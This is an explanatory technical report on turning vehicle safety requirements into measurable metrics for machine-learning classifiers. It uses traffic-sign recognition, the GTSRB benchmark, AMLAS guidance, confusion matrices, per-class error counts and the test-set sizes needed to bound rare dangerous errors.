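# Turning safety requirements into model metrics when some misclassifications are worse than others

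## Why a model's safety cannot be measured directly

Cars, hospitals and factories use machine-learning models (programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples) for jobs in which a wrong answer can injure someone. Developers of these systems need to argue that they are acceptably safe, and part of that argument concerns the model. But tests of a model measure how many examples it labels correctly, or how far someone could alter an input before the answer changes, not how much injury the model would cause.

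Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that misreading a 40 mph speed-limit sign as 30 mph has less impact on safety than misreading it as 70 mph. A plain count of mistakes gives both errors the same weight. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that because nobody can measure risk on the model itself, engineers have to translate safety into quantities they can measure. The rest of this report covers how to do that while preserving the difference between the two errors.

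### What a sign classifier takes in and puts out

In a car that reads road signs, detection software first finds each sign in the camera picture and cuts out a small image around it. A classifier then assigns that image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "speed limit 30" or "stop".

Most classifiers produce one number per class. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) describes an early sign-reading contest in which the top-ranked team resized every cropped image to 48 by 48 pixels and fed it to a neural network with 43 outputs, one for each class of sign. The outputs act as probabilities, so none is negative and they add up to 1. Suppose the network assigns 0.60 to "40", 0.35 to "70" and 0.05 to "30". The usual rule picks the largest, so the classifier answers "40", and the rest of the car's software may never receive the 0.35.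 In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) warn that these numbers may be poorly calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.9 need not be right nine times in ten.

The classifier's output doesn't include the car's speed, the traffic ahead or whether a person is watching the road. Those facts belong to the surrounding system. A system's *ML component* is the part whose behaviour comes from a trained model. Here, it is the part that reads signs. The brakes, the engine control and the driver are outside it.

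### Test sets and accuracy

A test set is a collection of examples with known correct answers that developers keep out of training. They run the finished model on these examples and compare its answers with the correct ones. Accuracy is the fraction of examples the model answers correctly.

The standard public collection of traffic sign images is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), described in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built it from about ten hours of daytime video that they recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010. It holds 51,840 images in 43 classes, and 12,630 of them form the test set. A passing car films the same sign roughly 5 to 250 times, depending on the car's speed. To keep slow traffic from adding too many near-identical images, the organisers kept exactly 30 images of each physical sign and dropped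 any sign with fewer, which left more than 1,700 signs.

Stallkamp and colleagues also put all 30 images of each physical sign in either the training set or the test set. If they had split the images at random, a model could have scored well by memorising particular signposts. They note that repeatedly tuning a model to the test set biases the results too. During the online round of the 2011 contest, a few teams submitted results many times, apparently adjusting their settings to the test set each time. The organisers had to cap submissions at ten per team, and they planned the final round around images that nobody had seen.

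In that final round the best entry, a committee of neural networks, reached 99.46% accuracy, or about 68 errors in 12,630 answers. The best human volunteer reached 99.22%, and 32 volunteers who shared the test set averaged 98.84%. The leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik, the Bochum institute that runs the benchmark, has an entry at 99.71%, or about 37 errors, so accuracy on GTSRB can rise very little further.

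The organisers scored every misclassification equally because, they said, every sign is equally important however often it appears. This reason is slightly odd, since counting every image equally gives common signs more weight than rare ones. The rule is sensible enough for a contest between recognition methods, but it doesn't account for how much harm each error could cause.

Models often confuse signs that call for different driving, so the harm from each error matters. Stallkamp and colleagues found that the errors of most methods, and of people, clustered among the speed limits and among the triangular danger signs. Classifiers that misread a speed limit usually mistook it for another speed limit, getting the round shape right but the number wrong. For the best human volunteer, speed limits accounted for more than 70% of all errors. GTSRB has no 40 sign, so the 40 mph example needs a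 substitute there, such as a 50 read as 30 or as 80. The class list of Gao and colleagues gives its limits as 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 km/h.

### Risk belongs to the vehicle on the road

In the car industry, the words "harm", "hazard" and "risk" have fixed meanings set by ISO 26262, a standard on the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. According to the glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, which reproduces the standard's wording, *harm* is physical injury or damage to people's health, and a *hazard*, in the general sense, is a potential source of harm. The standard narrows "hazard" to sources that arise from malfunctioning behaviour. The general sense fits a sign classifier better, because a classifier can misread a sign while every part of the car works as designed. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, a definition that FAME's *Risk* (2025),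 an entry in a vocabulary for automated driving, takes from the standard.

*Severity* is how bad a consequence is if it happens, and *probability* is how likely it is to happen. A very severe event can pose little risk if it almost never occurs.

Now take one wrong label, a 40 mph sign read as 70, and put it in four cars:

- The first car only shows the limit on the dashboard. The driver saw the real sign and ignores the display.
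- The second sets its cruise control to whatever limit the classifier reports. The road is empty, and the car speeds up to 70 towards a crossing.
- The third has the same cruise control but sits in a queue moving at 15 mph. Its distance control holds it there, and the wrong label changes nothing.
- The fourth compares the label with a stored map, finds a 40 limit on that stretch and discards the 70.

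The image, the classifier and the error are identical in all four cases, so each would count as one wrong answer on a test set. But only the second car puts anyone in danger, and how much danger depends on who is at the crossing.

According to the consultancy Kugler Maag, engineers in the car industry rate a hazard in a specific driving situation, such as headlights failing at night on a winding country road. They rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and whether someone could still prevent the injury. Engineers cannot determine any of these ratings from a set of cropped images of traffic signs.

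Other parts of the system can also change what the model has to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues note that a backup that doesn't rely on machine learning, like the map in the fourth car, may lighten the burden of proof on the ML component. A human who can step in also matters, but Hawkins and colleagues mention automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, and a driver who has stopped checking the display provides little backup.

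It helps to write the dependence out. For one kind of error and one kind of harm,

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{error}) \times \text{severity of the harm}$$

where the middle term is the probability that harm follows once the error has happened. A test set can help to estimate $P(\text{error})$. The other two terms depend on the vehicle and the road. For the car in the queue the middle term is close to zero, and a worse classifier would hardly change the risk.

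Gao and colleagues use a shorter form, $R = P \times S$, in which $P$ is the probability of a failure and $S$ is its potential impact. The severity of an *error* here includes both of the terms that a test set cannot supply. An engineer can therefore assign one severity to "40 read as 70", but that severity depends on assumptions about what the car will do with the label.

Even $P(\text{error})$ on a benchmark can differ from a car's error rate on the road. GTSRB scores single images, while a moving car gets many views of each sign and may combine them before acting. Correct views are less likely to outvote errors when the errors cluster on one sign than when the same number are spread over many signs. In the 2011 final, one overexposed right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the winning committee's errors, and the committee misread half of the images of that sign.

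### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose an engineer has decided that the car will drive at whatever speed limit the classifier reports. Even then, accuracy does not distinguish a safer classifier from a more dangerous one, as a small invented test shows.

The test set has 100 images each of 30, 40 and 70 mph signs. Classifiers A and B both label every 30 and every 70 correctly, but A reads ten of the 40s as 30, while B reads ten of them as 70. A *confusion matrix* shows such results in a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell counts how often that combination occurred.

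| True sign | A: "30" | A: "40" | A: "70" | B: "30" | B: "40" | B: "70" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 mph | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 70 mph | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Both classifiers answer 290 out of 300 correctly, an accuracy of 96.7%. A's errors are all predictions of 30 when the true class is 40, written 40 → 30, and B's are all 40 → 70. Each such pair of true and predicted classes is called a *confusion*. In a car that obeys the predicted label, A's errors cause some slow driving, while B's make the car drive 30 mph over the limit.

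The formula for accuracy shows where the difference disappears. If $C_{ij}$ is the number of images of class $i$ that the classifier labelled as class $j$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i C_{ii}}{\sum_i \sum_j C_{ij}}$$

The numerator contains only the diagonal cells, the correct answers, so moving ten errors from one wrong cell to another in the same row changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. There are six kinds of confusion with three classes and 43 × 42 = 1,806 with the 43 classes of GTSRB, and accuracy weights them all equally. A larger test set would only make the 96.7% estimate more precise for both classifiers.

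Accuracy can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose a third classifier makes five 40 → 70 errors and no others. Its accuracy is 98.3%, which is higher than A's. But if one 40 → 70 error does more than twice the harm of one 40 → 30 error, the third classifier does more harm in total than A. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would then choose the more harmful one.

A model may be able to reach 100% accuracy on a given test set, which would leave no errors there to weigh. But that result would apply only to the test images, and the model could still misclassify some of the many others it encounters on the road.

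### What engineers can measure instead

Hawkins and colleagues divide the measurable quantities into two groups and ask for requirements from both. *Performance* covers scores on a test set. These include accuracy and any other number computed from the confusion matrix, such as metrics that count 40 → 30 and 40 → 70 errors separately.

*Robustness* is the model's ability to keep performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it. The differences can come from the surroundings, such as a flooded road, or from the vehicle, such as a failing sensor. Measuring performance alone is not enough. GTSRB's images, for example, all come from daytime driving, so a score on them is no evidence of how well the model works at night. One way to test robustness is to apply a *perturbation*, which is a small change to an input, such as added noise, a rotation or a deliberately chosen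 change to the pixels. Engineers can then count how many answers are still correct, or measure an image's *point robustness*, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer for that image.

Good performance does not guarantee robustness. Gao and colleagues trained several networks on GTSRB and tested them on half of its test set, before and after altering the images with projected gradient descent. This attack adjusts the pixels in repeated small steps to make the network fail. At the weaker of the two attack strengths they tried, EfficientNetB0's accuracy fell from 98.16% to 55.47%, and VGG16's fell from 97.34% to 56.77%.

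After the attack, VGG16 was slightly more accurate than EfficientNetB0. But it made 195 errors of the kind that the researchers had rated as able to cause a serious accident, while EfficientNetB0 made 118.

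## From a road hazard to a requirement on the model

Gao and colleagues had to decide which errors were dangerous before they could count VGG16's dangerous errors. A test set doesn't show which errors are dangerous, so engineers have to start from an accident they want to prevent, work out what the car must do to prevent it, and then find something about the model they can count.

AMLAS, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, has six stages. The first two lead from hazards to requirements, and the other four cover data, training, verification and deployment. A *system safety requirement* states what the whole system must do or avoid to keep the risk from a hazard acceptable. An *ML safety requirement* restates it in a form that engineers can test the model against.

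### What the component has to do

Safety engineers first list the vehicle's hazards and analyse the risk of each. For every hazard, they work out which wrong outputs of the ML component could contribute to it. They must also write down how much risk is acceptable. To decide this, Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking at an existing system's performance, existing standards, or the judgement of experts in relevant fields, such as vehicle dynamics or law. The engineers then allocate part of each system safety requirement to the ML component, depending on what the rest of the car can do.

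The example in AMLAS is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Once the car is 50 metres away, the object detector has to find everyone on or close to the crossing and determine their positions correctly. This requirement doesn't refer to machine learning, and it would apply equally to a detector that used radar and hand-written rules. Hawkins and colleagues want it this way so that it reflects what the car needs rather than what a particular technology offers.

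Even this early step leaves out part of the hazard of a car hitting a person, because the requirement covers only perceiving people from one distance. If someone steps out from behind a parked van when the car is 20 metres away, the requirement as worded doesn't apply, and the engineers need another one.

### How a weakness in the model becomes a hazard

To work out which outputs could be dangerous, engineers need an account of how a flaw in a model leads to an accident. ISO 21448, another standard for road vehicles, provides one for cars in which nothing has broken. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, explain its chain of causes with a missed stop sign:

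1. The network has a weakness, which the standard calls a *functional insufficiency*. Here the network is brittle, meaning that small changes to an image can change its answer.
2. A *triggering condition* activates the weakness. Someone has placed an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to fool the network, in the scene.
3. The network produces a wrong output, or *output insufficiency*. It misses the sign.
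4. The car shows *hazardous behaviour* by failing to stop at the junction.

A misclassification does not always lead to a hazard. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for a different sign that also requires cars to stop. On a test set this counts as an error like any other, but the car still stops. An engineer who traces each wrong output to the car's behaviour can therefore leave some confusions off the list of dangerous ones.

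Abrecht and colleagues also argue that engineers need to consider what triggers a wrong output as well as the output itself, because different triggers can produce the same one. The network might miss a stop sign because of a patch, or because its training data contained no similar sign. Retraining it against patches would not fix the gap in the training data. A limit on missed stop signs must therefore specify the conditions in which it has to hold.

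### Restating the requirement in pixels

In the second stage of AMLAS, engineers turn the component's requirement into requirements on the model. They must replace risk with measures such as point robustness or the number of true positives on a test set (here, people the detector correctly finds). Hawkins and colleagues describe this translation in Note 9 of the guidance, which also contains the 40 mph example.

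Both measures answer a narrower question than the original one. The first measures how many of the people in a set of images the detector found, rather than how often the car will fail to notice someone. The second measures how much an image can be altered before the answer changes, rather than whether the car will cope with a dirty lens. Neither measure accounts for severity, and Note 9 gives no method for making the metric distinguish a 40 read as 30 from a 40 read as 70.

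For the pedestrian crossing, Hawkins and colleagues first restate "identify pedestrians" in terms of bounding boxes, the rectangles that a detector draws around objects. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. This requirement is weak on its own, because a detector could meet it by drawing no boxes at all or by drawing boxes that leave out people's lower legs.

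They then refine it into two performance requirements. The component must locate the specified feature in each frame to within 5 pixels and identify whether anyone is present in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. They also set two robustness requirements. The component must perform as required across the range of lighting it will encounter and identify people whatever their pose.

It's worth checking what 5 pixels could mean on the road. Take an invented camera mounted 1.5 metres above a flat road, looking straight ahead, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The feet of a person $d$ metres away appear

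$$y = \frac{1000 \times 1.5}{d}$$

pixels below the horizon, which is 30 pixels at 50 metres. If the detector puts the feet 5 pixels too high, $y$ falls to 25 and the person seems to be 60 metres away. If it puts them 5 pixels too low, the person seems to be 43 metres away. The requirement allows both errors, and either could move someone off the crossing as far as the car's software is concerned. A sideways error of 5 pixels comes to only 25 centimetres at the same distance. A car that measured distance with another sensor might not care about any of this, so whether 5 pixels is strict enough depends on the rest of the system.

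A detector can meet the accuracy figure without finding anyone. If people appear in 5% of the test frames, a detector that never reports a person is right in 95% of them. Hawkins and colleagues probably mean something closer to *recall*, the share of the people present whom the detector finds, but "accuracy" can also mean the share of frames classified correctly.

### The semantic gap

Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly intend a component to do and the explicit requirements they write for it. A learner driver told to watch for people at the crossing knows that this includes a child half hidden by a pushchair. Engineers who give the job to a model have to make such intentions explicit, and on an open road they cannot list them all. Developers of aircraft software also have to write precise requirements, but according to Note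 5, the gap is so large here because a model takes over perception and decisions from an accountable human.

Machine-learning developers often avoid the problem by leaving the requirement implicit in the data. They collect thousands of images labelled "pedestrian" and train the model to infer what the label covers. This is part of the appeal of machine learning (note 6), but the approach is least reliable for rare events such as accidents. The labels are also less consistent than they look. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their second labels matched their first only 81% of the time.

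Security, usability and interpretability count as safety requirements only if they affect how dangerous the model's output could be (Note 7). Performance and robustness requirements must concern the outputs that the hazard analysis identified, so a generic accuracy score for the whole model isn't enough.

Note 10 warns against relying on one measure. A detector that reports a person in every frame misses no one, but a car that stopped whenever the detector reported a person would never move. Hawkins and colleagues want requirements to focus on reducing the sources of harm while keeping performance good enough for the system to be useful.

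For robustness, Note 11 suggests listing the ways inputs can vary. Variation can come from the subject itself, from outside factors such as weather, or from known failings of the technology. For road signs, these might be different designs of the same sign, fog, and a camera that overexposes in low sun.

### Where a figure like 0.93 could come from

Hawkins and colleagues cite an earlier publication for the pedestrian figures and do not derive them. To justify 0.93, an engineer would have to work backwards from an acceptable risk, and the answer would depend heavily on how the car uses successive frames.

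Suppose 0.93 is the recall in a single frame, so the detector misses a given person 7% of the time, and the car reacts if it detects the person in at least one of five frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all five is $0.07^5$, or about one in 600,000. If the cause of a miss, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, affects all five frames alike, the chance is still 7%, or about one in 14. A recall of 0.93 could therefore be very cautious or unacceptable, depending on how strongly misses are correlated across frames.

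Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe such a derivation for stop signs in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the journal version of AMLAS. They start with a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs a car passes in 1,000 miles gives a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the car's rule for combining frames then determine what share of frames the detector has to get right. The car's top speed and its braking on a bad road surface determine how early the detector has to recognize the sign.

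From these factors they arrive at three requirements on the component:

- It must correctly detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a stop sign that isn't there must be under 1% in each frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Paterson and colleagues do not show their arithmetic, but an engineer can check whether the figures are plausible. Braking at a gentle 3 m/s², a car needs 80 metres to stop from about 49 mph, so the first requirement would not suit a faster road. At 30 frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1% would produce about 18 false stop-sign detections a minute, which is tolerable only if the car waits for several detections before it brakes.

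Paterson and colleagues then combine all three requirements into one, that the detector's mean average precision must be at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that rises when a detector finds more of the signs, reports fewer that don't exist, and draws boxes that overlap better with the true ones. The combined requirement no longer includes the 80 metres or the 1.2 metres. A detector could also make up for missing real signs by reporting fewer that don't exist, although the first error can send the car through a junction and the second can make it brake for no reason, which are different hazards. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that a single threshold can rarely capture safety.

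Paterson and colleagues recognise that the 0.90 limit needs justifying, and propose showing on the development data that boxes poor enough to break it also break the 1.2-metre limit. This seems to be the wrong way round. For safety, an engineer needs to know that every detector that breaks the 1.2-metre limit will fail the 0.90 test, because otherwise a detector could pass the test and still misplace signs. They do list how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question.

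### A calculation from failures per hour

Shahbeigi and Hawkins surveyed how engineers specify these requirements and concluded that AMLAS clarifies what engineers need to demonstrate but provides no detailed methods for doing it. They found few practical ways to trace a requirement on a model back to the requirement on the system. They also warned that high recall doesn't translate directly into safe operation, because the consequences of a miss depend on the situation.

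*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second. A model finds the lane markings in the camera image, and other software uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre. The paper's main requirements are as follows.

| Level | Requirement |
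|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays inside the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The car's estimated sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row; the permitted probability of failure is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |

Precision is the share of reported lane markings that are real. An engineer can trace each model figure up the table to a hazard, which AMLAS doesn't allow for its figure of 0.93. But the step from the perception level to the model level is weaker than it looks in the table.

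Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist from frame to frame and calculate that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, an accuracy of at least 0.973. They don't print the equation. The most obvious one, in which the probability of failure grows by their factor of 1.05 with every frame, would give a far stricter limit. They then lower the required accuracy to 0.889 after weighing the result against safeguards elsewhere in the car and against validation results. This allows about four times as many errors, and the paper has no calculation to support the change, so the requirement rests partly on judgement.

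An average accuracy requirement also does not limit consecutive errors. In a test of 10,000 frames, an accuracy of 0.889 permits 1,110 wrong ones. If most of these come in seven runs of 144 frames, and the position error exceeds 0.66 m throughout each run, the model meets its accuracy requirement but the car breaks the perception requirement seven times. Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that probabilities cannot deal with failures that recur whenever a particular kind of input appears. In their view, developers have to remove such failures, and must repeat the safety process if validation finds any reproducible failure.

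They also set a limit of 0.66 m on the mean squared error of the detected lane positions. But mean squared error is measured in square metres, and 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 m, which is more than the car can tolerate. This looks like a slip, of a kind that is easy to make when translating safety requirements into model metrics.

In the case study, Shahbeigi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of false lane marking: one reported where none exists, one reported too far away, and one reported too close. They judge the "too far" error to be less critical than the other two and write that this difference in hazard should guide the thresholds. But the precision requirement counts every false marking equally, so the distinction from the hazard analysis is lost when the model is tested.

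### Fires seen from orbit

A case from outside driving avoids some of these difficulties. In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) applied AMLAS to a planned group of eight small satellites. A neural network on each satellite checks images for fires and sends a short text alert to the ground. The safety analysis identified two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they go to a fire that doesn't exist and are unavailable for a real one.

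The designers took two of their three performance figures from an existing service they could compare against, the Fire Information for Resource Management System (FIRMS).

| What the alert service must do | What the model must do | Source of the model's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a fire to within 200 m | Mark only points less than 6 pixels outside the real fire | 6 pixels cover 180 m |
| Identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite captures | Identify 95% of fires that meet a published threshold for labelling active fires | FIRMS misses 5% |
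| Raise false alarms no more often than FIRMS | Report a non-existent fire at most 52 times a month | FIRMS averages about 52 a month in the US |

A fourth requirement, to inform the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting, remained a requirement on the wider system because meeting it depends mostly on how often a satellite passes overhead. AMLAS allows this, provided engineers record which requirements the model does not cover.

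The 95% in the model's requirements comes from the alert service, which must identify 95% of all active fires that its instruments capture. The model's version covers fewer fires because it excludes low-intensity fires, fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres and anything that burns at night. The limit on false alarms also became looser. FIRMS produces about 52 false alarms a month among roughly 5,000 detections across the United States, but the satellites' target area was Oregon. A model that raised 52 false alarms a month in Oregon alone would meet its requirement and still be much worse than FIRMS.

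Comparing a model with an existing service is also limited by the quality of that service. The comparison can show that the model is no worse, which is a reasonable standard where people already accept the service and responders may be able to check an alert against observations from the ground. There is less time for such a check when a car is about to brake.

Still, the wildfire requirements treat missing a fire and reporting a nonexistent one as separate hazards, each with its own limit, so a better score on one cannot make up for a worse score on the other. The single score for stop signs loses this distinction. Separate limits are easy to set for two kinds of error, but a speed-sign classifier with six classes has 30, so its engineers need to group the confusions by the hazard they lead to.

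### Checking the requirement before checking the model

A model can meet a requirement that was wrong. Hawkins and colleagues therefore include a separate validation step, in which engineers check whether meeting the ML safety requirements would keep the system safe. They name two common methods. Domain experts can review the documents, or engineers can build a simulated system that meets the requirements and observe it in a set of driving scenarios.

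Engineers can use simulation to test a requirement before training a model. They can replace the model with an artificial component that makes errors as often as the requirement allows, and in the most harmful way it allows. If the requirement on a sign classifier is "accuracy of at least 96%", the substitute could get 4% of signs wrong, always by reading a speed limit of 40 as 70. The simulated car would then speed through towns, and the engineers would learn that the requirement was inadequate. If the substitute made its errors at random instead, they might not notice.

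Neither method is complete, because a simulation covers only the scenarios that someone thought to include, and reviewers may share the assumptions of the people who wrote the requirements. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use in hospitals revealed a hazard that its designers had missed. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue on its map. A classification test would count that as a true positive. The discovery led to a new look at the original hazard analysis. The stages of AMLAS are meant to feed back into one another in this way.

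Validation also does not examine the trained model. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the behaviour people intend, the behaviour they specify and the behaviour the system ends up with, and they note that two networks can perform equally well but have quite different weaknesses. Expert review and simulation compare the intended behaviour with the specified behaviour, so the trained model must still be tested to find out whether it behaves as specified.

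### A requirement for speed signs

Suppose the car in the earlier example, which drives at whatever limit its classifier reports, has a classifier with six classes: 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 mph. The hazard is that the car travels far above the limit because of a misread sign. If engineers decide that "far above" means 20 mph or more, the forbidden confusions are those in which the reported limit is at least 20 mph higher than the true one.

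| True sign | Forbidden answers |
|---|---|
| 20 | 40, 50, 60, 70 |
| 30 | 50, 60, 70 |
| 40 | 60, 70 |
| 50 | 70 |
| 60 and 70 | none |

That makes ten forbidden confusions out of 30. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a template for requirements that includes the context, the metric, the limit and the number of inputs over which it applies. An ML safety requirement along those lines could read:

> For each true speed limit, the classifier must give a forbidden answer in fewer than 1 in 10,000 single images and the correct answer in at least 90%. This applies to daytime images taken in dry weather or light rain, with the sign at least 30 pixels high. Both thresholds must also hold when the sign is tilted by up to 10 degrees.

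All the numbers are invented. In a real project, the 1 in 10,000 would have to come from a tolerable rate of speeding incidents, the number of signs a car passes and how it combines successive images. The limit isn't zero because no finite test can show that an error never happens, and showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 already takes a great many images.

The requirement includes the 90% clause because a classifier that labelled every sign "20" would never produce a forbidden output, but it would make the car drive so slowly on fast roads that other drivers might run into it. The clause on tilted signs covers a small part of robustness, and a full requirement would list many more conditions.

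This requirement distinguishes classifier A from classifier B, which accuracy could not do because both scored 90% on the 40 mph signs. B read 10% of those signs as 70 mph, a thousand times the permitted rate. A made no forbidden errors, but 100 images of each sign are far too few to show that it meets the limit.

The list of forbidden confusions is still crude because each error is either on it or not. Reading a 40 speed limit as 60 counts the same as reading a 20 as 70, and reading a 20 as 30 outside a school isn't on the list.

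## Counting errors class by class

To check a classifier against the speed-sign requirement, engineers have to count its errors separately for each sign. The usual measures for this are recall and precision. Both come from information retrieval, where a document is either relevant or not, so engineers have to adapt them slightly for a classifier with many possible answers.

### Recall and precision for one class

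Pick one class, such as 40 mph, and treat every other class as "not 40". Each test image then falls into one of four groups:

- A *true positive* (TP) is a 40 sign that the classifier labels "40".
- A *false negative* (FN) is a 40 sign that it labels as something else.
- A *false positive* (FP) is some other sign that it labels "40".
- A *true negative* (TN) is some other sign that it labels as anything except "40".

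If $C_{ij}$ is again the number of images of class $i$ that the classifier labelled as class $j$, then for class $k$

$$TP_k = C_{kk}, \qquad FN_k = \sum_{j \neq k} C_{kj}, \qquad FP_k = \sum_{i \neq k} C_{ik}$$

The false negatives are the other cells in the class's row, and the false positives are the other cells in its column. From these counts,

$$\text{recall}_k = \frac{TP_k}{TP_k + FN_k}, \qquad \text{precision}_k = \frac{TP_k}{TP_k + FP_k}$$

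Recall is the share of real "40" signs that the classifier classifies correctly. Precision is the share of its "40" predictions that are right, so it also depends on how common each sign is in the test set.

Take an invented classifier D and test it on 100 images of each of four signs.

| True sign | "30" | "40" | "60" | "70" | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
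| 40 mph | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 60 mph | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 70 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Precision | 90.9% | 100% | 100% | 90.9% | |

For 40 mph there are 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and no false positives, so recall is 90/100 and precision is 90/90. For 30 mph, recall is perfect, but 10 of the 110 predictions of 30 mph are wrong, so precision is 100/110. Every error counts twice, because misclassifying 40 mph as 30 mph is a false negative for 40 and a false positive for 30.

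True negatives are less useful when there are many classes. *Specificity* is the share of signs other than 40 that the classifier labels "not 40", or $TN/(TN+FP)$. With 43 classes, a classifier that guessed at random would still have a specificity of 42/43, or 97.7%.

Scores for separate classes or groups of classes can reveal weaknesses that overall accuracy hides. In the 2011 GTSRB final, a random forest (a vote among 500 decision trees) read 96.14% of all images correctly, but Stallkamp and colleagues report that it read only 87.50% of the signs that end a restriction. A simpler linear classifier scored 95.68% overall and 85.83% on those signs. The linear classifier tended to mistake other round signs for speed limits. Stallkamp and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, a third of which is speed limit signs.

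### Different errors with the same recall and precision

Hawkins and colleagues suggest the number of true positives as one possible proxy for risk. Classifier D has 90 true positives for the 40 mph sign. We can tell from this count that D misread ten images, but not whether it read them as 30 or 70.

Precision helps a little, because ten 40s read as 70 would lower the precision of "70", but it doesn't show which signs were misread as 70. Suppose classifier E gives the same answers as D except that it reads ten of the 40s as 70 and ten of the 60s as 30. The confusion matrix keeps the same diagonal and the same row and column totals, so D and E have identical recall and precision for all four classes. Yet E makes ten of the errors that the speed-sign requirement forbids, while D makes none, since 60 → 70 is only 10 mph too fast.

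As the number of classes grows, recall and precision leave more of the individual confusion counts undetermined. Once the class sizes are known, recall and precision for $K$ classes fix at most $2K - 1$ independent totals, but there are $K(K-1)$ kinds of confusion. For the 43 classes in GTSRB, that is 85 totals and 1,806 kinds of confusion. Any score computed from recall and precision, such as their harmonic mean, the *F1 score*, has the same limitation.

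To separate 40 → 30 from 40 → 70, then, engineers have to look at the off-diagonal cells themselves. They can also add up a chosen group of cells. If $F_i$ is the set of forbidden answers for true class $i$, the rate that the requirement limits is

$$\text{forbidden rate}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in F_i} C_{ij}}{\sum_j C_{ij}}$$

For the 40 mph sign, this is zero for D and 10% for E.

### How many images a rare error needs

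A model's true rate for a confusion can be well above zero even if a test finds no such errors. This may be true of D, which made no 40 → 70 errors on 100 images.

Suppose D misreads a 40 as a 70 with probability $p$ on each image, independently of the others. The probability that it makes no such error on $n$ images is $(1-p)^n$. For $n = 100$, this is 0.6% if $p = 5\%$ and 37% if $p = 1\%$. A test with no such errors on 100 images therefore makes a rate of 5% hard to believe, but a rate of 1% is still plausible.

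By convention, engineers draw the line where the probability of a clean test falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if $n$ independent trials produce no errors, the error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher than that, a test of that size would produce no errors less than 5% of the time.

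For D, the bound on 40 → 70 is about 3%. The ten 40 → 30 errors don't affect it. Neither do images of other signs, however many there are, because only images of 40 signs provide evidence about how often the classifier classifies a 40 as a 70.

To show that the error rate for a class is below 1 in 1,000, the engineers need about 3,000 images of that class with no errors. The speed-sign requirement sets the limit at 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 images per class. It forbids certain answers for four of the true speed limits, so the engineers would need about 120,000 images in total, with no forbidden answers. If one image in a class gets a forbidden answer, the bound for that class rises to about $4.7/n$, and the engineers need about 47,000 images of that class.

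A classifier that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. If its true rate of forbidden answers is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it will make 1.5 such errors on average in 30,000 images and has only a 22% chance of making none. Even at 1 in 100,000, that chance is just 74%. Developers therefore need either many more images than the rule of three suggests or a model far better than the requirement.

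### Thirty images of the same sign

GTSRB has 12,630 test images, an average of about 294 for each of its 43 classes. Classifying all 294 images of a class correctly would show only that the error rate for that class is below about 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take ten times as many images.

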